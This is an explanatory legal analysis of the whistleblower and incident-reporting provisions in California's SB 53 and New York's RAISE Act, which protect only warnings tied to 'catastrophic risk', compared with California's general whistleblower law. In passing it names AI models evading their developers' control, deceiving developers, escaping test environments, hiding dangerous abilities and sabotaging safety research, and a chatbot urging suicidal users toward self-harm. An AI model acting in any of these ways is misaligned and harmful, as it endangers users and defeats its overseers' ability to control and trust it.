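# The catastrophic-risk limit on whistleblower protection and incident reporting in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

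## The two laws and the ideas they use

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) regulate the safety of the most powerful AI models. Both require the companies that train these models to publish safety plans and report a narrow class of serious incidents to the state. SB 53 also bars these companies from punishing certain employees who warn of a "catastrophic risk", a term that covers only deaths, injuries and property damage on a very large scale.

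Much of what goes wrong inside an AI company falls short of a catastrophic risk. A model may treat one ethnic group worse than others, a company may keep data it promised to erase, or a product may harm some of its users. California's general employment statute protects employees who report such a problem if it breaks a law, whatever the subject. The common claim that these employees have no statutory protection is therefore too broad, though it is largely right in California when the problem is harmful but lawful. New York employees depend on their state's general law because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause.

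### Whistleblower protection and the duty to report incidents

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines whistleblower protection as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people, generally employees, who report misconduct, illegal activity, fraud or other wrongdoing in an organisation. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion or other punishment for the report. A report for which the law prohibits retaliation is a protected disclosure. The protection does not require the company to fix the problem or any official to investigate it.

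Every whistleblower law has to settle who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what a worker can get from a court if the employer retaliates. Most existing laws cover all of an organisation's employees, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, and the open question in AI is whether to add contractors. This matters because AI companies often use contractors to evaluate their models and test them with simulated attacks, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. SB 53 covers fewer people than most such laws when the warning is about catastrophic risk. It protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

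For bias, privacy and consumer harm, the most important part of a whistleblower law is what a report must be about. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, uses a violation-of-law standard, under which the worker must reasonably believe that the report reveals unlawful conduct. New York's general statute includes a public-danger standard, which also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Under either standard, a worker who turns out to be wrong is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

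SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. The law protects a covered employee who reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists. If the employer retaliates, the worker's main remedy is a lawsuit, in which a court can award damages and order the employer to stop.

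Incident-reporting laws place a duty on the company. Bommasani and colleagues compare them with the systems regulators use to collect reports of drug side effects and aircraft incidents. The legislature decides which events count, what the report must contain, who has to file it and which agency receives it. The duty usually covers events that have already happened, and a company that fails to report one risks a fine. Reporting duties do not themselves protect employees, but they connect with whistleblower protection in one way. A company that fails to report an incident has broken the law, so an employee who reveals the failure is reporting a violation. LawAI counts this among SB 53's main gains.

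### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). It applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These thresholds exclude most firms that sell AI products. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on a model licensed from another firm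 is not a frontier developer, so SB 53 gives its staff no protection, whatever they discover. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, though that count is almost a year old.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risk it finds in using its models internally. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report with each new model and must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per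 violation from a large frontier developer.

Nearly all of these duties use the same term, "catastrophic risk". SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and about the framework for managing it. A developer that lied in public about its tests for racial bias would not ordinarily breach SB 53, though it might breach consumer-protection law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. In March 2026 New York replaced its text with that of the State Senate's *S. 8828*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new text uses California's thresholds of computing power and revenue and follows most of SB 53's wording, but its rules on reporting and penalties differ. Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a repeat violation can cost a large frontier developer up to $3 million.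 The act applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy and names New York and Illinois as states that have adopted its approach.

### Why AI employees asked for special protection

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names. The letter argued that the companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments and stand to lose money by doing so. It concluded that employees were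 therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated".

The letter's list of risks goes beyond catastrophe. It starts with the entrenchment of existing inequalities, goes on to manipulation and misinformation, and ends with loss of control over AI systems and possible human extinction. The letter's concerns would have covered an engineer with evidence of a biased hiring model. The letter asks companies, not legislators, to act. It asks them to drop agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have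 failed.

The demand about agreements arose from a recent practice at OpenAI, which asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper had seen the document, and Willison (2024) quotes her description. The ban on criticism lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Employees who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the letter, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

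OpenAI retreated within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and should never have had such a provision in its documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May 2024 the company released most former staff from the agreements and told them it would not cancel vested units. These accounts give good evidence that OpenAI made the threat, but none that it carried it out. A threat can still be enough to keep people quiet. William Saunders, another signatory, told a Senate hearing that September that anyone who did not sign would lose all their equity. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, quoted his testimony in December 2025.

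Even before SB 53, California barred employers from adopting rules or policies that stop employees from telling the authorities about a suspected violation of law. But an employee worried about a danger that no law addressed had no such right to invoke against a contract that barred them from reporting it. SB 53 now forbids a frontier developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. It does not mention equity or non-disparagement by name, and a promise not to criticise the company in the press differs from a promise not to go to the Attorney General.

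### What the California expert panel recommended

In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader AI safety bill, and asked three scholars to lead a working group on frontier AI policy. The group's final report, by Bommasani and colleagues, came out on 17 June 2025. State Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, presented the bill as following from the report. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations and as "much narrower" than SB 1047.

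The panel called whistleblower protections a key instrument of transparency but left open who they should cover. It said wider coverage may bring stronger accountability but also costs more, since developers may need new reporting channels and legal arrangements for outsiders. This position was more cautious than some later accounts suggest. The San Francisco Public Press, for example, wrote that the panel recommended shielding all employees, contractors and third parties. The panel also declined to argue for or against any particular bill, and it deliberately left aside enforcement and non-disclosure agreements.

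Its most relevant passage concerns risky conduct that is legal. The panel noted that many existing protections focus on violations of law, yet a company can do something plainly risky, such as releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy, without breaking any law. It therefore said policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities". The suggestion sets no threshold of deaths or dollars and leaves open how far beyond lawbreaking the protection should reach.

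In April 2025, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) commented on the panel's draft in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025). It urged the panel to cite the language that existing statutes use to protect disclosures even when nobody has broken a law. It also worried that readers might think protection required a breach of company policy. The final report kept company policy as an example and left out the statutory language. The Legislature then wrote its own standard, which protects covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk.

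### The definition of catastrophic risk

In SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that arises when a frontier developer builds, stores, uses or deploys a model. The danger must be that this activity contributes materially to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property and the loss of it exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing one of these things:

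- helping someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

A risk must meet all of these conditions. Serious injuries count along with deaths toward the threshold of "more than 50" people. The words "foreseeable and material" set no minimum probability. The list of conduct excludes some very large harms. LawAI points out that a cyberattack does not qualify if a human directs the model to carry it out, however much damage it does. The single-incident condition may exclude other large harms. If one model threatened hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times, the deaths might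 not count as one incident.

The term does not cover a risk from information that a model outputs if the public can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. It also does not cover a risk from lawful activity of the federal government, or from harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

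A loss in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. If a scandal cuts a developer's market value by $2 billion, none of that loss counts towards the $1 billion threshold. The San Francisco Public Press took this rule to limit what a whistleblower could sue to recover after a fall in the share price. The statute reads more naturally as a rule about the threshold, because the definition of catastrophic risk uses the same phrase, "damage to, or loss of, property".

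SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice, with one difference. The version that governs companies' duties uses the term "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The version for whistleblowers, in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, uses "foundation model", so a covered employee can also warn about a smaller general-purpose model that a frontier developer has built. The RAISE Act repeats the companies' version almost word for word, including the exclusions and the rule on equity.

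### Three test cases

Three hypothetical cases show what the definition leaves out. In each, an employee has found a real problem. The employer is always a large frontier developer, so its size does not rule out coverage. Each case has a lawful and an unlawful version.

**The hiring model.** An engineer finds that a model for ranking job applicants gives lower scores to one ethnic group. In the unlawful version, the developer uses the model to choose its own staff, and the lower scores are unrelated to ability to do the job. Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act both prohibit this kind of discrimination. In the lawful version, the gap comes from a criterion the employer can justify, such as a technical certificate that the work requires and that fewer members of the group hold, and no fairer test would serve as well. Discrimination law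 can allow such a criterion despite the gap.

Neither version comes close to a catastrophic risk. Nobody dies or suffers a serious injury, and a lost job offer is hard to describe as damaged property. The rejections are also thousands of separate decisions rather than a single incident. Above all, ranking applicants unfairly is not among the listed kinds of conduct, so even a billion dollars in lost wages would not qualify.

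An engineer finds that the company still keeps conversations on its servers that users have deleted, and trains new models on them. In the unlawful version of this case, users have formally asked for deletion, the company has confirmed it, no legal exception applies, and the chats remain there with names attached. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives consumers a right to have a business delete personal information it has collected from them. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that SB 923, from the state's 2026 session, extends this right to information a business has collected about consumers from other sources. The original right already covers the chats, since the users typed them.

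In the lawful version, the company's terms state that the delete button only clears a chat from the user's own history, and that the company removes anything that could identify the writer before training on the chat. Properly de-identified data is not personal information under the privacy act. Many users would still be dismayed to learn that the company trains on chats they deleted.

The unlawful version does not fall under the $1 billion limb, even though SB 53's definition of property for companies' duties includes intangible property. The conduct does not qualify, because people at the company decided to keep the chats, and no model stole them or escaped anyone's control. The answer could differ if a model, without supervision, broke into another firm's systems and caused more than $1 billion in damage.

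A tester finds that a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves. A 2025 California law, SB 243, requires operators of "companion chatbots", which simulate a social relationship, to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content. In the unlawful version of this case, the operator has no such protocol. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes an amendment, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", that also requires a documented risk assessment for child users and independent child safety audits. WilmerHale notes that Newsom signed the amendment on 10 September 2026 and that it lets a child who suffers actual harm from a violation sue.

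In the lawful version, the users are adults and the operator has done everything these statutes require, but in very long conversations the protocol fails and the chatbot begins to agree with users that they should die. This is the lawful version whose lawfulness is least certain, since a bereaved family might still sue over a defective product. It assumes only that the company has not violated any statute or regulation.

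The chatbot comes closest to a catastrophic risk because people may die, and with millions of users the deaths could exceed 50. But they would happen one at a time, in separate conversations over months, and LawAI doubts that such deaths would count as a single incident. The conduct is also a poor fit. A chatbot that says such things on its own may well be acting without meaningful human oversight, but the statute covers that conduct only if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft when committed by a human. California treats deliberately encouraging a suicide as a separate felony, which the statute does not list.

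## Whom SB 53 protects, and for reporting what

None of the three test cases involves a catastrophic risk, but SB 53 also protects employees who report that a company has broken SB 53 itself. Both protections are in section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces in full. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for giving certain recipients information that the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals either of these things:

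- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports or false statements.

### The covered employee

SB 53 protects only employees who are "responsible" for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The statute does not define "responsible", so who is covered depends largely on how that word is interpreted. Under section 1107, a critical safety incident can be harm from the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, or certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer.

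The definition could cover a large share of a company's staff if read broadly. LawAI gives the example of information security staff, who help prevent the theft of model weights by protecting the company's systems, and so are in some sense responsible for that risk. A narrow reading might cover only the safety team, or only its members who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, but that a court may have to decide.

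The definition of a critical safety incident that applies to whistleblowers helps the security engineer, because it covers a theft of weights even if the theft only damages property. The definition for companies' own reports requires death or bodily injury, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing of 11 September 2025.

Even on the broad reading, coverage depends on an employee's duties, not on what the employee knows. A salesperson who sees evidence that a model has tried to escape its test environment has no protection under section 1107.1 for reporting the danger. LawAI sees one advantage in this limit, since people whose job is to assess such risks are likely to make better-informed reports.

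The section does not protect contractors, consultants, unpaid advisers or board members. The Assembly committee noted that excluding contractors leaves out red-teamers, who test models by simulating attacks, and outside auditors. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that the job is really employment, but the contractor would have to win that case before starting a whistleblower claim. The definition also does not mention former employees, whom OpenAI's departure agreements were meant to keep quiet.

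### Reporting a danger or a violation

An employee who reports a danger does not have to prove it, but must have reasonable cause to believe it exists. LawAI regards this standard as generally friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported an early draft of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage a risk would cause, which overstates the test.

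Rosenberg's worry has some basis, because the employee's belief must be reasonable on every element of catastrophic risk, including the number of victims. On LawAI's reading, a risk of 49 deaths would not be enough. Few people at an AI company could confidently predict whether a new kind of failure would kill 30 people or 300, and LawAI expects this uncertainty to deter them from reporting.

The danger must also be to public health or safety. Suppose a model could, without supervision, steal $2 billion from banks. That may well be a catastrophic risk, since the definition includes loss of property. Whether the theft endangers public health or safety is much less clear, and an employer could argue that a warning about it falls outside the section.

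Some guidance describes the protection as broader than it is. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, lists disclosing internal safety failures and raising concerns about inadequate security among the protected acts. Section 1107.1 protects these acts only if the problem creates a catastrophic danger or violates SB 53. An employee who relied on the guide's list could lose their job and have no claim under this section.

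An employee who reports a violation of SB 53 does not have to show any danger, so the threshold of 50 victims does not apply. LawAI's examples of violations include making misleading statements about the company's safety framework, failing to follow the framework, failing to report a critical safety incident, and omitting required information from a transparency report. Employees whom SB 53 does not cover can report these violations under California's general whistleblower statute, and section 1107.1 expressly preserves that right.

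### An example: the complaints against OpenAI

In 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The February complaint concerned a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Midas argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

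OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. Its tests had not found that ability in the model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had only proxies for such autonomy, not a definitive test. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

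The September complaint depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the policy document that SB 53 requires. It sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company committed to assigning each new model a tier in every category. The safety documents for three later releases, the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, gave no tiers. Midas alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it said remained the foundation of its approach. Midas objected that this framework does not assess loss of control.

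Outsiders can see only what OpenAI published, so they cannot tell whether its staff assigned the tiers and left them out of the public documents or never made the assessments. A member of the risk team would know, and could tell the Attorney General under section 1107.1 without showing that anyone was in danger. The employee would keep the protection even if OpenAI turned out to have complied, as long as it had been reasonable to believe otherwise. In a dispute like the one in February, OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous would help an employee who had read it as Midas did.

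### Warnings before any harm occurs

The San Francisco Public Press reported that SB 53 protects employees only if the problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. The outlet's comparison table goes further, marking reports made before harm occurs as "not protected". Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also argues that employees should be able to report concerns before they result in "these dramatic occurrences".

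This criticism confuses two parts of the law. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm. But the term "critical safety incident" does not appear in section 1107.1, and it affects whistleblowers only through the definition of a covered employee, someone who deals with the *risk* of such incidents. The report must concern a danger that the company's activities "pose", or a violation. An employee does not have to wait for a nerve agent to be released before warning that a model could help someone release one. When the Public Press asked Senator Wiener whether the law protects warnings made before harm, he replied, "I think it would be before or after," and the wording supports him.

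The critics are closer to right about smaller harms. Suppose a covered employee fears that a model will escape its developer's control and kill one person. That death would be a critical safety incident, and preventing it may be the employee's job. But section 1107.1 does not protect the warning, because one likely death is not a catastrophic risk. If the person dies and the company fails to report it, the employee can then report a violation. For such harms, the employee may well have to wait until someone is hurt before a report is protected, unless the company has already broken SB 53 in another way.

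### Where a report can go, and which contracts are void

Outside the company, section 1107.1 protects reports only to the Attorney General and federal authorities. Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this matters little because the section lets employees use a whistleblower hotline that California's Attorney General runs, and the US Attorney General is a federal authority in any case. Her more serious doubt, which LawAI shares, is whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, so an employee who wants to be safe would go to a federal agency.

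The list of recipients for employees' warnings of danger omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives companies' reports of critical safety incidents. The list may also exclude a company lawyer or personnel manager, because a colleague who receives a report must also be a covered employee, unless that colleague is a superior of the person reporting. The general statute has no such requirement, so this requirement matters mainly for dangers that break no law.

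SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Since the ban includes enforcement, it should also stop a company from relying on an agreement signed before 2026. A separate clause forbids the developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report that the general statute protects. That clause covers reports about bias, privacy and consumer harm, provided the problem breaks a law. However, it bans only entering into such a contract, not enforcing an old one. Luskin points out that SB 53 also does not stop companies from requiring private arbitration of disputes.

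### Notice and the anonymous channel

Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights. It can either display a notice in each workplace and give new and remote staff an equivalent, or send a written notice every year and have each employee acknowledge it. A company that sends notices only to covered employees has to decide who they are. Anyone who receives one then has useful evidence that the company considers them covered.

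Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports from covered employees. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. The directors should therefore learn of a serious complaint even if the managers involved want to conceal it.

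LawAI doubts that reports made through the channel will stay anonymous. If only covered employees can use it, few people could have written a given report, and the section does not expressly forbid the company to look for the author. The section also does not rule out a channel run by the company's own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

An employee may use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Good faith requires only that the belief be honest. Protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which means that the facts must also support the belief. LawAI points out that an employee can therefore be allowed to use the channel without being protected from retaliation. For example, a tester might use it to report an honest suspicion, based on one strange result, that a model is hiding dangerous abilities.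 If the tester's name leaks, the company demotes them, and a court finds that one strange result was not reasonable cause, the tester has no claim under section 1107.1. A cautious employee would therefore gather more evidence before using the channel, even though it is meant to catch problems early.

### What an employee can win in court

An employee who sues must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment (the preponderance of the evidence standard). The statute clumsily refers to an activity "proscribed" by the section. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft with the same wording, took this to mean the protected report. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters because a company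 can nearly always find another reason to dismiss someone.

The employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could, for example, suspend a dismissal while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the section. When deciding on temporary relief, it must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. A court may award legal fees to an employee who wins.

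It is less certain whether a whistleblower can recover damages. Section 1107.1 lists only injunctions and legal fees as remedies, and Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) concludes that no others are available. LawAI assumes that damages are available too. Luskin notes that the section does not explicitly provide for back pay or compensatory damages, which whistleblower laws typically include, and she predicts litigation over the question.

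Whether an employee can claim damages probably depends on the type of report. Section 1107.1 adds its remedies to those of all other California laws, so an employee who reported a violation could also claim damages under the general whistleblower statute. Compensation is less certain for the employees SB 53 newly protects, those who warn of a danger that breaks no law. They cannot use the general statute, so they would need a court to read damages into section 1107.1 or would have to rely on California case law, which already allows claims for dismissals that violate public policy.

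LawAI puts the public penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation under existing law, compared with up to $1 million when a large frontier developer breaks SB 53's other rules.

### What the Attorney General does with reports

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Attorney General must keep the identities of callers to the hotline and their employers confidential during the initial review of a call, and must refer the call to the appropriate authority. The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the enacted text, also exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets the public request state documents.

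If the employee reports a violation of SB 53, the Attorney General can sue the company. A report about a danger that breaks no law could also be fully protected, but it might lead to no action. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene in that case, and no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report on the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The annual report will contain only anonymised and combined information. It should give the first official indication of how much employees use section 1107.1. It will not show how many AI employees report discrimination or privacy violations, because the section does not cover those reports.

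### How the Legislature narrowed the bill

Earlier drafts protected far more people. In the California Legislature's draft of 27 March 2025, "employee" included corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk. According to the Assembly committee's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the July draft protected all of a developer's employees and, in a separate clause, outside firms that assess catastrophic risk and those firms' staff. The California Legislature's analysis of the 2 September text, *SB 53* (2025), still described protection for "employees and contractors". The 5 September text protected only covered employees.

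| Text | Whom it protected | Danger they could report |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March 2025 | Employees, officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers working on the risk | A "critical risk" to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| 8 July 2025 | All employees, plus outside risk assessors and their staff | A catastrophic risk to more than 100 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
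| 2 September 2025 | Employees and contractors | A catastrophic risk, with the threshold lowered to more than 50 people |
| 5 September 2025 | Covered employees only | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk |

Lowering the threshold for deaths and injuries favoured whistleblowers, but most other changes did not. The July draft counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" and included cyberattacks in which a model assisted. By 5 September the harm had to come from a single incident, and a cyberattack counted only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight.

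The record shows only in general terms who wanted these changes. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill's authors had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", and listed the removal of contractors among the results. At the hearing on 11 September, Wiener said he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, said the last amendments resulted from negotiations with the Governor's administration and stakeholders. CalMatters, a California news organisation, published the transcript containing both statements as *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

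Sunny Gandhi, also of Encode, told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm protected insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the bill. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name those involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

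This is good evidence that companies wanted narrower protection and that the Governor's office took part in the final negotiations, but it does not show who proposed the definition of a covered employee. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another industry association still objected to the whistleblower section after the amendments.

### The three test cases under section 1107.1

The engineer who finds that the hiring model gives one ethnic group lower scores is probably not a covered employee, since ranking job applicants has nothing to do with critical safety incidents. Section 1107.1 would not protect the report even if the engineer were covered, because discrimination is not a catastrophic danger and a breach of discrimination law is not a breach of SB 53.

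The engineer who finds the deleted chats is more likely to be covered, because someone who works on data systems may also help keep model weights secure. The report's subject still keeps it from qualifying. In the unlawful version, the only benefit of coverage would be that the company could not make the engineer sign a contract that forbids reporting the privacy violation to the authorities. A covered engineer in the unlawful hiring case would have the same benefit. Neither engineer would have it in the lawful versions, because SB 53's rule on contracts covers only reports that the general statute protects.

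The tester who finds that a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves is the most likely of the three to be covered, especially if they are on a safety team. The chatbot also poses a real danger to public health, but that danger has to result from a catastrophic risk, and separate deaths over several months probably do not. At the September hearing, Wiener mentioned models that had tried to get children to kill themselves and said that this "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill".

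The tester might have another route if the company has promised in its SB 53 framework to assess harmful manipulation, as OpenAI has. Failing to carry out that assessment could violate SB 53, and the tester could report the violation. The company could answer that SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, so a promise about other risks does not bind it under the act. In the lawful version, the tester cannot use this route because the company has kept all its promises. A tester who honestly believed that the deaths amounted to a catastrophic risk could still use the anonymous channel, but would have no claim under section 1107.1 if a court found the belief unreasonable.

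## Reports of broken laws under California's general statute

SB 53 does little for the three employees in the test cases. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code does much more when the problem breaks a law, because it covers all employees and every subject, even if nobody is in danger. It also binds employers of every size, including those that are not frontier developers.

### What an employee can report, and to whom

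Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information that the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. This protects employees who tell any government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation, and those who testify to a public body conducting an investigation.

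The protection applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". Without those words, a company could argue that an AI tester's report was not whistleblowing because finding faults is the tester's job.

The statute also protects employees who have reported nothing. According to CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce's guidance service for employers, it covers employees whose employer believes they may report. An employer also may not punish an employee because a family member has made a protected disclosure. LawAI criticised SB 53 for leaving out relatives, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The general statute does cover relatives when the report is about a broken law.

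Refusing to take part in an activity is riskier for an employee than reporting it. The statute protects an employee who refuses to join an activity that "would result in a violation", but that clause does not refer to reasonable belief. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly believes that a biased model breaks the law is protected when reporting it, but may not be when refusing to work on it.

### Lawson v. PPG: mixed reasons for a dismissal

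For years, California courts disagreed about how an employee should prove retaliation. Some used a three-step test that the US Supreme Court had devised for discrimination cases. In its last step, the employee must show that the employer's stated reason is a pretext.

Wallen Lawson looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's hardware stores in Southern California. By his account, his supervisor told him in 2017 to tint slow-selling paint in colours that no customer had ordered. Lowe's would have to sell the tinted paint at a deep discount, and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and refused to take part. PPG eventually stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him. Some months later it dismissed him for poor performance, and he had often missed his sales targets. A federal trial court rejected his claim because he could not show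 that poor performance was a pretext for dismissing him.

In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), Justice Kruger held for the California Supreme Court that the three-step test does not apply. The employee only has to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision, which can be true even if the employer also had legitimate reasons. The employer then has the burden of proof, under the clear-and-convincing standard that SB 53 copies. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated against Lawson.

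### Kolla's: telling the employer what it already knows

In 2014 a bartender at Kolla's, a nightclub in Orange County, complained to the owner that she had not been paid for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. A California appeals court held that her complaint was not a "disclosure", because the owner already knew about the unpaid wages.

In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report is protected even if the recipient already knows of the violation. Protecting only reports of new information would have left a second employee unprotected for reporting the same problem, and investigators would have lost a source of corroboration. At an AI company, a whole team may have access to test results showing that a model is biased. After *Kolla's*, the company cannot defend firing an employee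 for reporting the bias by arguing that managers already had the results.

According to Liu, the statute also requires the employee's belief to be objectively reasonable, and it does not protect a report that involves only disagreement over "discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics, or other nonactionable issues". A dispute over how long to test a model before release is such a disagreement unless a law governs the testing.

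### What an employee can recover

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, and the court can award legal fees if the employee wins. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide to California employment law by a firm that represents employers, notes that the Legislature added the fee provision in 2020 despite the objection that it would encourage employees to sue instead of settling.

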